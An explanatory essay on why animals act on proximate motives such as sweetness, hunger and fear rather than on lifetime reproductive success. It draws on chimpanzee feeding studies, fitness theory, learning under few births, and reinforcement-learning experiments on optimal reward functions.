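# Why organisms do not pursue fitness directly: lifetime reproductive success and the motives behind everyday decisions

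## Fitness, motives and the argument in outline

Evolutionary biologists explain much of what animals do by its effect on reproduction. Inherited tendencies spread when they lead animals to leave more surviving offspring. This can happen without animals trying to leave offspring, and trying would not necessarily help them leave more. Most biologists and economists who have written on the question think that an organism needs more immediate goals, such as food or safety, because a count of descendants is almost no help in deciding what to do in the next minute.

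A wild chimpanzee holding a ripe fruit can eat it or drop it and reach for another. She eats it because it is sweet and she likes sweet things. She has that taste because, among her ancestors, those who liked sugar ate more of the energy-rich food in the forest and left more offspring, so the taste spread. Both explanations can be right, but only the sweetness has to play any part in her decision.

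Taste alone can guide much of an animal's choice of food. Norlén, Sjöström and colleagues (2018), in *Taste responsiveness of Western chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes verus) to five food-associated saccharides*, let three zoo chimpanzees drink for one minute at a time from two bottles, one of plain water and one of sugar water. The animals preferred the sugar water even at 20 millimoles of sucrose per litre, which is about seven grams of table sugar per litre and much less concentrated than the sugar in ripe tropical fruit. Such short trials largely rule out any effect of the sugar after swallowing. The sample was small, but the result for fructose was close to those of two earlier studies.

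The link from fruit to offspring took far longer to find. *Diet and Reproductive Function in Wild Female Chimpanzees* (Thompson and Wrangham, 2008) used twelve years of records, covering more than 22,500 hours of observation, from one community in Kibale National Park, Uganda. Females conceived sooner when fruit consumption stayed high across months, and their oestrogen levels rose during seasonal peaks in the fruits they prefer. The finding about conception is a correlation based on 12 pregnancies, though it fits the way human ovaries respond to energy supply. A chimpanzee who chose food by its effect on conception would have to detect, between one mouthful and the next, an effect that researchers could barely detect with twelve years of data.

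The story about her ancestors is an inference, since nobody watched the taste for sugar evolve, but comparison between species gives it some support. Cats lack a working receptor for sweetness. *Is sugar as sweet to the palate as seeds are appetizing*, a study of taste in the South American monkeys called sakis, attributes this to cats' meat diet, because selection no longer removes mutations that break the receptor gene when sugar hardly matters to an animal.

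### Two kinds of explanation

Natural selection happens when individuals differ in some trait, their offspring inherit the difference, and the difference affects how many descendants they leave. Stevens, in *The Evolutionary Biology of Decision Making*, defines fitness as the expected number of those descendants. Biologists usually use the expected lifetime number of surviving offspring, though they have other measures for other purposes. Because fitness is an expected number, a type of chimpanzee does not become less fit when lightning kills one healthy young member. Fitness is an average over the lives of many organisms of the same type, with their good and bad luck included, so no single animal can observe it.

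*Cause and Effect in Biology*, by the zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961), is the classic statement of how selection relates to the causes of behaviour on a given day. Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August, and gave four causes. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. It has a genetic constitution, acquired over the history of its species, that makes it respond to certain cues; the screech owl nesting beside it lacks this constitution and does not migrate. The days had grown short enough to make the warbler ready to leave. A mass of cold air passed over that day. Mayr called the day length and the cold air, which acted on the bird's physiology, proximate causes, and the lack of food in winter and the inherited constitution ultimate causes.

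A proximate explanation gives the mechanism that produces a behaviour in the individual, and an ultimate explanation gives the reason selection favoured the trait. The warbler leaves in time without knowing anything about winter because it responds to day length, which falls every year before the insects run out.

Mayr thought that biologists had argued needlessly because they treated the two kinds of explanation as competitors. One of his cases was the tadpole. Earlier writers had explained its growing legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any time, even when it is far too young to live on land. Loeb was right about the thyroid, but the legs are still an adaptation for walking on land. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the question into four: a behaviour's mechanism, its development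 in the individual, its function and its evolutionary history. The first two are proximate and the last two are ultimate. The word "ultimate" is slightly unfortunate because it wrongly suggests a final goal that the animal has in mind.

### Drives, rewards and learned preferences

A proximate motive is any internal state that directs choice in the present, such as hunger or a liking for sweetness. Some motives are drives, which grow stronger as a bodily variable, such as the amount of water in the body, departs from its normal range. The word "drive" is also associated with a model from Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour. He pictured each behaviour as having its own store of energy, which builds up until the animal releases it by performing the behaviour. Biologists have largely discarded that model, according to *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, a review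 of farm animal welfare, although some behaviour does resemble it. People who lose sleep make up for it afterwards, and cows prevented from lying down lie down more once they can. Thirst does not require such a store of energy, because it arises when the brain detects that the body is short of water.

A primary reward is an event that reinforces behaviour without the animal having learned that it is good. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, gives the taste of food to a hungry animal and a pleasant touch as examples, and estimates that there may be about a hundred unlearned rewards and punishers, each with different genes underlying it. A learned preference is a liking an animal acquires for something because it predicted a primary reward. A young chimpanzee may at first have no liking for the look of a particular fruit, but after she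 has eaten some and found it sweet, the sight of it is enough to make her climb the tree. Drives and rewards interact. Once an animal has eaten its fill of a food, it stops working to get more, unless the behaviour has become a habit (Rolls, 2025).

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case against fitness as a guide to single decisions goes as follows.

1. Natural selection sorts types of organism by their reproduction over whole lifetimes.
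2. Organisms make decisions over much shorter periods: seconds, hours, days.
3. The effect of one decision on lifetime reproduction is usually delayed, faint beside everything else that affects reproduction, and mostly unknown to the organism that decides.
4. To choose between options, an organism needs a signal that is available at the time of choice.
5. So selection favours organisms whose motives respond to present signals that correlate with reproduction.

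In *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, Price and Jones (2020) argue briefly that fitness is not a reasonable metric for decisions because its timescale exceeds the decision-maker's lifespan. Organisms therefore rely on proximate systems that work faster and leave room for feedback and learning. Price and Jones measure fitness as the long-run growth rate of a type, which outlasts any individual. The claim is a little weaker if fitness is a count of offspring, since the total is more or less settled by the time the animal dies, but that is still too late to guide everyday choices such as which fruit to eat.

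The mismatch between premises 1 and 2 does not prove much by itself, because a distant goal can sometimes guide immediate choices. Near the end of a chess game, a strong player can calculate all the way to checkmate and pick each move for that reason alone. In the middle of the game, checkmate may be forty moves away, and nobody can calculate that far. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, uses the chess program Deep Blue to make this point about evolved preferences. The program can search only a small number of moves ahead, after which it has to score the position by the pieces left on the board and a summary of how they stand. The score is a proxy, a quantity that a chooser pursues in place of another with which it correlates. Whether a distant objective is useful for choosing the next move depends on how much of the way there the chooser can foresee, so the argument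 depends mainly on premise 3.

This holds up well for the chimpanzee. Even if a single fruit did tip her into conceiving that day, the birth would come some 230 days later, and the infant's survival would remain in doubt long after that. Nothing would mark out that fruit as the cause either, because it would be one of a great many. In the Kibale records, ripe fruit took up about 68 per cent of the chimpanzees' feeding time in an average month. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence*, a review of how brains and machines process information, makes the more general point that an agent cannot directly sense or control the links between its behaviour and its long-term survival, and has to work through things that it can sense or control.

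Some decisions, such as leaping away from a leopard, do have a large, immediate effect on lifetime reproduction. Even then, fitness adds little as a guide, because fear of leopards produces the same leap without any thought of offspring. As Stevens explains, selection works on heritable decision processes through the actions they generate and the outcomes that follow. A process that gets the animal out of reach will therefore spread whatever the animal's motive. Premise 5 requires only that a signal correlate reasonably well with reproduction. *Neuroethology of reward and decision making*, a review of reward in animals and their brains, describes rewards in similarly loose terms, as proximate goals that "tend to enhance survival and mating success".

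The argument gives a reason for selection to equip animals with motives for food and safety, but it does not show that an animal with those motives would gain nothing by also caring about its descendants. Humans are the difficult case, because they understand how reproduction works. Price and Jones add two considerations that the numbered version leaves out. Organisms keep meeting new situations for which selection could not have prescribed a response, and gathering and processing information uses resources. Both are reasons for selection not to favor an animal that has to work out the reproductive consequences of everything it does.

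"Poor objective" means a poor guide to choice, and implies no judgement of what anyone ought to value. Price and Jones say that natural selection has no agency, and Mayr had been blunter: the behaviour of an individual is purposive, but "natural selection is definitely not". Selection therefore has no wishes for an organism to fulfil or disappoint. Confusion can arise because writers on this subject, including Price and Jones, like to compare selection to an employer who cannot supervise the staff and so has to design their incentives. Taken literally, the comparison would imply that a chimpanzee who eats for pleasure is being slightly disloyal. Someone who decides on reflection to care about having many descendants is not making a mistake, nor is someone who doesn't care, but that goal will not be enough to guide everyday decisions such as what to eat for lunch.

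### Three gaps in time

The complaint that fitness works on too long a timescale can mean three different things. People often treat them as one, although each has its own cause and remedy.

One problem is that the result of a choice arrives too late to correct the next one. Animals can learn well when results come quickly. In a 1978 experiment that Robson describes, great tits chose repeatedly between two options that paid out with unknown probabilities, and the birds came within 5 per cent of the best payoff theoretically possible. Offspring arrive much more slowly. *Human uniqueness*, a comparison of human and chimpanzee life histories, calculates an average of about 3.6 years between chimpanzee births, and only about one chimpanzee in ten survives to complete her potential fertility. A female who relied on births to learn which fruit to eat would get only a handful of results in her lifetime,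 with thousands of meals between them. Sweetness gives her a result as soon as she bites.

Late feedback would matter less to an animal that could foresee the result, but that depends on how far ahead it can plan. Field observations in *What animals do not do or fail to find* show that chimpanzees leave their sleeping nests earlier when the figs they are heading for are far away, so that they arrive at about the same time as they would at a nearby tree. They are planning hours ahead, which is still far short of the time to a birth. Foresight also does little for an animal that will not wait. Marmosets, small South American monkeys, refuse to wait more than about 20 seconds for three times as much food, according to Stevens, while apes will wait for minutes. Those experiments measure patience, not planning, but an animal would need both to base its decisions on its lifetime reproduction. A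 goal such as reaching the fig tree is near enough to plan for.

The remaining gap arises because motives evolve over many generations, and the environment can change faster than that. It does not depend on how well the individual learns or plans. Stevens gives this slow pace as a reason why animals with every decision written into their genes would be badly adapted, and why selection has favoured learning. But learning helps only up to a point, because an animal learns in pursuit of rewards it did not choose. If sweetness stops going along with good nutrition, as it has in modern human diets, quick feedback and careful planning will just get the animal more sugar. In a forest that never changed, this gap would close completely, but the chimpanzee would still need her sweet tooth, because her offspring would still be far in the future when she picked the fruit.

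## What natural selection can be said to maximise

The argument's first premise is that natural selection sorts types of organism by their lifetime reproduction. Many biologists go further and write that selection maximises fitness. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* quotes a behavioural ecology textbook as saying that individuals "should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness". Most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that such a statement can be justified. The two groups disagree partly because "fitness" and "maximise" each have several meanings.

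### Offspring, relatives and growth

Lifetime reproductive success, the simplest measure, is the number of surviving offspring that one individual produces, which a field biologist can count. Fitness is the average of that count over a whole type. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, uses fever to show that individual counts can mislead. Even if fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still leave the fewest offspring, because they were the sickest to begin with. A biologist who only correlated fever with offspring would conclude that fever does harm. To find out what selection favours, one would have to compare animals that do and don't run a fever when infected, at the same exposure to infection.

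Counting only an animal's own offspring misses one way for an inherited tendency to spread. A sister carries many of the same genes, so a tendency to help sisters can spread through the sisters' young. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when this happens. Under Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them, which is one half for full siblings and one quarter for half-siblings. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own and her full sister raises three more as a result. Then *c* is 1 and *rb* is 1.5, so the tendency spreads. If she helps a half-sister instead, *rb* is only 0.75 and the tendency dies out.

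Inclusive fitness is the measure that goes with Hamilton's rule. It adds the offspring an animal would produce without help from others to the extra offspring its behaviour gives its relatives, with each extra offspring weighted by the animal's relatedness to that relative, *r*. It leaves out the young that the relatives would have had anyway, because counting them would include the same chick in the totals of its parents and all its aunts and uncles.

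Neither measure is enough when good and bad years alternate. Among organisms that live for one year, reproduce without sex and die, one type might leave 1 offspring per head in odd years and 3 in even years, an average of 2, while another leaves 1.9 every year. The varying type has the higher average, but populations grow by multiplication. Over any two consecutive years the varying type multiplies by 1 × 3 = 3, and the steady type by 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61. After 20 years the varying type has multiplied 59,049-fold (3¹⁰) and the steady type about 376,000-fold (1.9²⁰). If the two types started in equal numbers, the steady type makes up about 86 per cent of the total.

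The long-run growth rate predicts which type wins. Here it is the geometric mean of the yearly multipliers, the constant multiplier that would give the same growth overall. It is 1.9 for the steady type and the square root of 3, about 1.73, for the varying type.

### Shared and individual risk

Now suppose that each individual of the varying type independently has an even chance of leaving 1 offspring or 3 each year. In a large population, about half the individuals leave 3 in any year, so the type doubles every year. After 20 years it has multiplied a little over a million-fold (2²⁰) and has easily outgrown the steady type. Yet each individual faces the same odds as one born in a randomly chosen year of the alternating type.

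Luck that varies independently between individuals averages out within the year, before the population multiplies. A large population can therefore keep doubling even if each member has an independent 50% chance of leaving no offspring, as long as those that do reproduce leave four each. When the whole population shares the same luck, a bad year leaves fewer individuals to reproduce in the next good one, and a single year without any offspring ends the type, however good its other years were.

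If a coin toss decides whether each shared year is good or bad, the varying type has about one chance in four of being ahead of the steady type after 20 years, but only about a 4 per cent chance after 100. Its expected growth over 20 years is still a million-fold, because a few histories with unusually many good years pull the average up. So the usual definition of fitness, an individual's expected number of offspring, predicts which type will spread when risk is individual but can give the wrong prediction when risk is shared.

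Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, argue that selection favours animals that are neutral towards individual risks to their number of offspring and more averse to shared ones. The result depends partly on dividing time into separate generations. Robatto and Szentes showed in 2013 that the contrast disappears if births and deaths happen continuously at rates that do not depend on age. Robson and Samuelson showed in 2019 that it generally returns once the rates depend on age, although individual risk is then not always better than shared risk. Oprea and Robalino found some experimental support for the distinction. People in their experiment treated the two kinds of risk differently even when they shared the risk only with others in the laboratory, though the risks did not affect their number of offspring.

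### The individual as a maximising agent

Shared risk long looked like an obstacle to treating animals as maximisers, because the geometric mean describes all the carriers of a genotype together and, as Grafen (1999) writes in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, "this body of individuals does not make decisions". Grafen instead counts an individual's offspring relative to what the rest of the population produces in the same year. One offspring in a population of ten is then a larger share of the species' future (a tenth) than a thousand offspring in a population of a million (a thousandth). Grafen shows that the strategy with the highest geometric mean for the absolute number of offspring also has the highest ordinary average for the relative number, provided that organisms can evolve any mixture of the available strategies.

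Adding a third type to the two above illustrates this. Each of its members has a 19 per cent chance of living by the varying rule and otherwise lives by the steady one. The type leaves about 1.73 offspring per head in bad years and 2.11 in good years, and after 20 years it has multiplied about 416,000-fold, more than the steady type. Once the whole population mixes in this way, an individual on the varying rule leaves 0.58 times the population's average number of offspring in a bad year and 1.42 times in a good one. An individual on the steady rule leaves 1.10 and 0.90 times the average. Both average 1 over the two years, so by this measure, which applies to individuals, none would gain by switching rules.

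Grafen aims to show under what assumptions a genetic model and a model of a rational chooser lead to the same behaviour. He does not suppose that organisms calculate any of this. If the two models agree, biologists can go on asking what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its fitness. Field biologists have routinely worked on that basis since the 1970s, as Grafen observes in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (2008).

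One reason to doubt that natural selection maximises fitness is frequency dependence, where the success of a trait depends on how common it is. A bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their light and water. This is a large advantage while trunks are rare. When every plant has one, they shade each other, and all of them put resources into wood that could have gone into fruit. Selection has then lowered the average fitness of the population. Birch cites models in which frequency dependence leaves a population stable at a minimum of fitness. Birch also cites a 1964 model by Moran in which average fitness falls even without frequency dependence, because offspring inherit new combinations of their parents' genes.

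This refutes the idea that selection always improves the population as a whole. It is less damaging to Grafen's claim, which is about individuals. A tree without a trunk would be shaded by its neighbours, so each tree is still doing the best it can given what the others do. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium.

Sickle-cell anaemia is harder to reconcile with the claim about individuals. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are the fittest, because they resist malaria without the anaemia that two copies cause. But on average, a quarter of the children of two such parents have no copy and another quarter have two. The population therefore settles at a mixture in which many people do not have the fittest combination of genes. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares such a population to a streetcar at a temporary stop. New mutations may eventually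 move it on, and its final stop will be a Nash equilibrium. That may be true, but it is a prediction about which mutations will occur. Birch concludes that there may be no universal principle of maximisation, and recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether those conditions held for a given trait.

Social behaviour adds a further restriction. *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* finds that one can always construct a quantity that individuals behave as if they were maximising, but that it matches fitness only when the effects of different individuals' traits simply add up. The effects don't simply add up when, for example, two hunters can bring down an animal together but neither can do it alone. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, adds that selection proceeds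 by small improvements to what already exists, so it can get stuck at a solution that is only better than similar ones, whereas a rational chooser would compare all the options.

Chance also matters, through genetic drift, which is random change in how common a gene is. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation which raises the number of offspring by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population, because such a mutation is usually lost by chance while it has few carriers. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also mention relaxed selection, as with the cats' broken sweetness receptor. They agree with the economist Herbert Simon that organisms adapt well enough to get by but do not generally optimise.

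Even a perfect maximiser would not necessarily have a goal. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) holds that evolution has none, although the organisms it produces can behave in goal-directed ways. Biologists often talk as if an organism had the goal of fitness. They may say, for example, that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they will die and doesn't want to waste resources on them. According to a review of Okasha's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks such talk is useful only if the thing described has unity of purpose. Organisms meet this condition more readily than genes or groups do.

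Nearly all of an organism's genes reach the next generation by the same route, so they benefit from the same behaviour. The genes in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, are an exception in most plants because they are passed on through seeds but not pollen. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant making pollen can therefore spread if it makes the plant produce slightly more seeds, even if the plant passes on fewer copies of its other genes. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, conclude from such conflicts that fitness cannot strictly belong to an individual, only to genes or inherited designs.

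### Executing adaptations

An animal can have a goal without aiming at the effect that selection favoured. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day and so keep the light around them roughly constant. Constant light is the goal of the behaviour, and the plankton respond to the light, but the advantage is probably that they avoid predators.

Symons, Tooby and Cosmides think that past selection left animals with mechanisms, and that these mechanisms, together with present circumstances, produce all evolved behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides write that an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". They were arguing against researchers such as Robin Dunbar, who had suggested in 1988 that a single deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, might underlie the variety of social behaviour within a species. Tooby and Cosmides think this view confuses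 the effect of selection with the aims of organisms, by assuming that organisms must be striving to raise fitness because selection tends to raise it.

The two views lead to different research. Unrelated children who grew up together in small groups on Israeli kibbutzim took little sexual interest in each other as adults. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism that dampens attraction between people who were close in early childhood. Among our ancestors, such people were usually siblings. A researcher who assumed that people maximise their fitness would instead look for some advantage in avoiding these particular partners. Tooby and Cosmides complain that such a researcher can always find one by adding enough assumptions. Symons likewise holds that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, so the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone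 today.

A system can execute instructions and maximise something at the same time. Deep Blue does both when it computes scores for its possible moves and picks the highest. But nobody has found anything in a chimpanzee that computes her expected number of offspring, so "maximiser" can only describe the results of her behaviour, and only to the extent that they happen to be good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the view for a general audience in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, whose title comes from a phrase of Tooby and Cosmides. A Phillips screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because the purpose of turning screws was in its designer's mind, not in the tool. Taste buds did not even have a designer. Yudkowsky distinguishes the cause of a taste bud, a long series of ancestors who liked sugar and reproduced, from what it leads to today and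 from what eating chocolate means to the person who eats it. He separates all three from its structure, a sensor connected to the circuits that learn from reward, which is the only one of the four that exists in the animal.

### Strength and target

Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* questions the common statement that evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness. Sotala argues that selection has no constant target. Pale peppered moths were the norm in England until soot blackened the trees around factory towns. Birds then found the pale moths more easily, and dark ones became the norm until the air grew cleaner and the pale ones returned. Sotala thinks that saying selection favoured fitness throughout these changes adds nothing, because whatever selection favours has higher fitness by definition.

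Sotala supports this with an imaginary breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, in which 60 per cent of the copies of a colour gene are the pale version. All 36 of the palest moths breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. If each of them passes on 100 copies of the gene, the pale version leaves 45 copies for every original copy, and the dark version leaves 32.5. These fitnesses measure how strongly the breeder favoured each version. But the breeder was selecting for pale moths, and it would be odd to say that the aim was fitness.

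Academic writers had said similar things. *Concepts of fitness and selection* considers four definitions of fitness and argues that under each, fitness measures the intensity of selection, so one can state the basic theory of evolution without the word "fitness". Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, describes two traditions in philosophy, one of which defines selection by differences in fitness and the other by a trait's causal effect on reproduction. Sotala in effect takes the second view.

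The breeder example is weaker than it looks, because the breeder already prefers paleness before any moth breeds. Nothing in a wood full of birds corresponds to this general preference. Darkness spread in the sooty woods, and paleness in the clean ones, because the moths that had it survived to leave more young. This fits Schulz's formula, in which selection favours the fittest of the traits available at a given time, since the fittest trait can change.

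If fitness is an expected number of offspring, a fitter type can fail to spread, so it is also not true by definition that the fitter type spreads. Haldane's favourable mutations, for example, are fitter than their rivals and usually disappear. Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, distinguishes two uses of a concept of fitness: predicting how gene frequencies will change, and providing a standard by which a trait counts as improved. Sotala's account works well for prediction but is less helpful as a standard of improvement, which biologists need when they ask why moths are so well camouflaged in such different woods.

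Another reply comes from a commenter on Sotala's essay, who notes that a dragonfly could not pursue fitness because its brain is too small to represent the idea. A bigger brain would need space and energy that a dragonfly cannot spare, so it would lower the dragonfly's fitness. Even a process that only favoured fitter dragonflies would therefore produce dragonflies that do not pursue fitness.

### How much the argument needs

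The case against fitness as a guide to single decisions does not depend on most of these claims. Its first premise requires that animals have kept or lost their motives largely according to how those motives affected reproduction. Grafen, Birch and Sotala can all accept that, and Sotala's moths changed colour by the same process. The premise holds even though average fitness falls as a forest fills with trunks, because trunks still spread by helping the plants that had them leave more offspring. The motives also need not be the best possible ones. A taste for sugar only had to do better than the alternatives that arose among the chimpanzee's ancestors.

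Drift could undermine the premise if chance had determined which motives animals have. Chance is unlikely to have produced hunger, which depends on many parts of the body and brain working together. Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection is the only known natural process that can build and maintain something so complicated. Drift may well explain small differences in taste between species.

The choice between measures of fitness matters more when risk is involved. A chimpanzee who loses an infant in a hungry year cannot tell from that loss alone whether she was unlucky or whether every female in the forest lost one too. But the long-run growth of her type depends on which of these happened.

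## Why an animal cannot learn from its own reproductive success

A mother who loses an infant in a hungry year cannot tell whether she did anything wrong. Perhaps she ate too many leaves and too little fruit, or perhaps she chose as well as any mother could have. To learn the answer from her own births, she would have to try each diet several times and compare the results, but she will have far too few births for that.

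### Too few births

Robson and Robalino reduce the problem to a choice between two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, an average of 5/3. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise, an average of 4/3. An individual that does not know which is better tries each once, then commits to the one that produced more offspring. If both produced the same number, it picks at random.

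A wins outright with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the options tie with the same probability. The individual therefore commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and to the worse option one time in three. The choice it commits to produces 14/9 offspring on average. An individual with an inherited preference for A averages 15/9 without any trials. This advantage of about 7 per cent compounds over generations. If the two types start in equal numbers, and only offspring from the committed choice count, the type with the inherited preference is about twice as numerous after ten generations.

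Trying each option more often would reduce the mistakes. Suppose the individual tries each one *n* times and commits to the option with the higher average. Let *d* be the true difference between the options and σ² the variance of the number of offspring, which measures how much luck there is in a single trial. An average over *n* trials has variance σ²/*n*, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/*n*. That difference roughly follows a bell curve centred on *d*, and the individual goes wrong when it falls below zero. One draw in twenty from a bell curve falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre. For an error rate of 5 per cent, *d* must therefore equal 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

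*n* = 2 × σ² × 1.645² / *d*²

In Robson and Robalino's example the variance is 2/9 and *d* is 1/3, so *n* is about 11. Eleven trials of each option would produce 33 offspring on average, whereas in a population of constant size each couple has two who survive to replace them. This is an easy case because A is 25 per cent better than B. The number of trials needed rises with the square of the precision required. If the options average 1.5 offspring with a variance of 0.25 and differ by 1 per cent, the individual needs about 6,000 trials of each.

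When two options differ by 1 per cent in reproductive success, an animal that chooses at random loses only half a per cent on average, so it has little to gain from learning which is better. But a type that always chose correctly would outgrow a type that guessed, and would double its relative numbers in about 140 generations. Selection can therefore act on differences much too small for any animal to notice. Even so, most new mutations with so small an advantage disappear by chance, although in a large population the same mutation may arise many times.

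The inherited preference is an advantage only if A remains the better option. If which option was better varied at random from one individual to the next, a fixed preference for A would be wrong half the time and average 3/2 offspring. The experimenter, who tries each option just once, would do better, averaging 14/9.

To make up for having few births each, animals would have to pool their experience, with each female watching what the others ate and how their infants fared. Even the researchers at Kibale, who did something like this and kept written records, could barely detect an effect.

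### Delay, credit and death

The example also makes learning easier than it would be in life, because there are only two options, the result arrives at once, and nothing else affects it. A real birth comes after thousands of choices about food, company and where to sleep, any of which may have made a small difference. Researchers who study learning call the difficulty of separating these effects the credit-assignment problem.

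Suppose that the 1 per cent difference is the combined effect of 1,000 equally important choices. Each choice accounts for a thousandth of it, so learning about one in isolation would take a million times as many trials, or about six billion for each option. The animal could bring the number back to 6,000 by treating the thousand choices as one, for example by eating figs at every opportunity until the next birth and leaves until the one after. But it would have to guess correctly which choices belong together, and a chimpanzee would have to stick to each diet for more than three years to get a single result.

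An animal cannot learn from some of its most important mistakes, because they kill it. A chimpanzee that ignores a leopard may not survive to learn from the mistake. Chimpanzees that fear leopards, for whatever reason, are more likely to survive and pass the fear on, so the fear becomes more common over generations even though no individual learned from the deaths.

### Inherited values, learned odds

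Meals are much more frequent than births, so an animal can learn a good deal about food from its own experience, provided it starts with some measure of what food is worth. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) made this idea precise. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent chooses, or appears to choose, whatever maximises that number. In Robson's model, an individual faces a two-armed bandit, a problem named after the slot machine. It can pull either of two levers as often as it likes, but it does not know how likely each lever is to produce each outcome.

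Suppose the levers are two patches of forest. A visit that yields no fruit adds nothing to a female's rate of producing offspring, one fruit adds 3 units, and two fruits add 4, because the second is worth less to an animal that has just eaten the first. Patch X always yields one fruit. Patch Y yields two fruits 60 per cent of the time and none otherwise. A female who counted fruit would come to prefer Y, which yields 1.2 on average. If she instead gets 0, 3 and 4 units of enjoyment from no fruit, one fruit and two fruits, she will average 3 units in X and 2.4 in Y, and will come to prefer X. After about 30 visits to Y, the chance that luck still makes Y seem better is about 5 per cent. She can learn this without giving birth, even in a forest that none of her ancestors ever saw.

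Robson shows that this works in general. If the utility function is based on the expected rate of producing offspring, a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities adapts quickly to any set of odds and leads to the best choice. Conversely, any rule that makes the best choice whatever the odds must behave as if it contained this utility function. This second result concerns only choices and leaves open what goes on in the brain.

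In a sense, Robson's animal maximises its expected offspring, but it does so by valuing outcomes that occur many times in a life. Its ancestors' reproduction has already set how much it values each outcome relative to the others. As Robson and Robalino describe it, evolution sets the utility of the outcomes, and the individual learns their probabilities.

Vromen objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson overlooks other ideas in evolutionary theory, and that taking them seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Births are so few that an animal needs some more frequent signal, but separate rules for separate problems could supply one without any common scale of utility.

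### Searching for the best reward

Computer simulations can test how a learner does when its goal is fitness itself. An early program by David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991) combined evolution with learning. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020), each of its agents had two neural networks, one that chose actions and one that evaluated the agent's situation. Evolution set the starting state of both. During its life, the agent adjusted the first network to earn better evaluations from the second, which stayed fixed.

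Most later work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and comes to favour the actions that lead to the most reward. Programmers usually write the reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers, to describe the task they have in mind. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of reward function as a problem to solve.

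Their method takes one kind of learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions and a range of environments. An agent lives a whole life in an environment drawn at random, learning all the while to get as much as it can of one candidate reward. A separate fitness function *F* then scores the complete history *h* of that life. The optimal reward function *r*\* is the candidate with the highest average score:

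*r*\* = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)]

The search over rewards avoids the credit-assignment problem because it compares only the totals of whole lives, much as selection does. The agent still faces the problem within its life, and some rewards make it easier to solve than others. The candidates include fitness itself as a reward, so by definition the best candidate does at least as well as fitness. The experiments were needed to find out how large the difference is and what the best reward functions reward.

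In the first experiments the agents used Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After each step it moves the estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus 0.99 times its highest estimate for any action in its new situation. The first time it finds food, only the last step before the food gains in value. The next time it passes that way, the step before that gains, and so on backwards. These estimates correspond to an animal's learned preferences, and the rewards to its primary rewards. The factor of 0.99 makes distant rewards count for less, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004 per cent.

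### Thirst and play

One of the experiments, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four connected rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. Each time the agent eats, it stops being hungry for one step and gains a point of fitness. Drinking never earns a point, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with a probability of 10 per cent at each step after a drink. The locations of the food and water stay the same throughout a life of 75,000 steps but change from one life to the next.

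Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many led to more eating than the best reward based on eating alone, and all of these gave a lower reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. The best one gave the agent −0.05 for each step it was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for each step it was only hungry. The size of the difference also mattered, because agents penalized too heavily for thirst kept themselves well watered but did not eat often enough.

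Water was useful in every environment, so a dislike of thirst could be part of the reward function. The location of the water differed in each life, so the agent had to learn it. An agent rewarded only for eating could also have learned to use water, because Q-learning eventually finds the best behaviour if the agent keeps trying everything, but much of its life would have passed by then.

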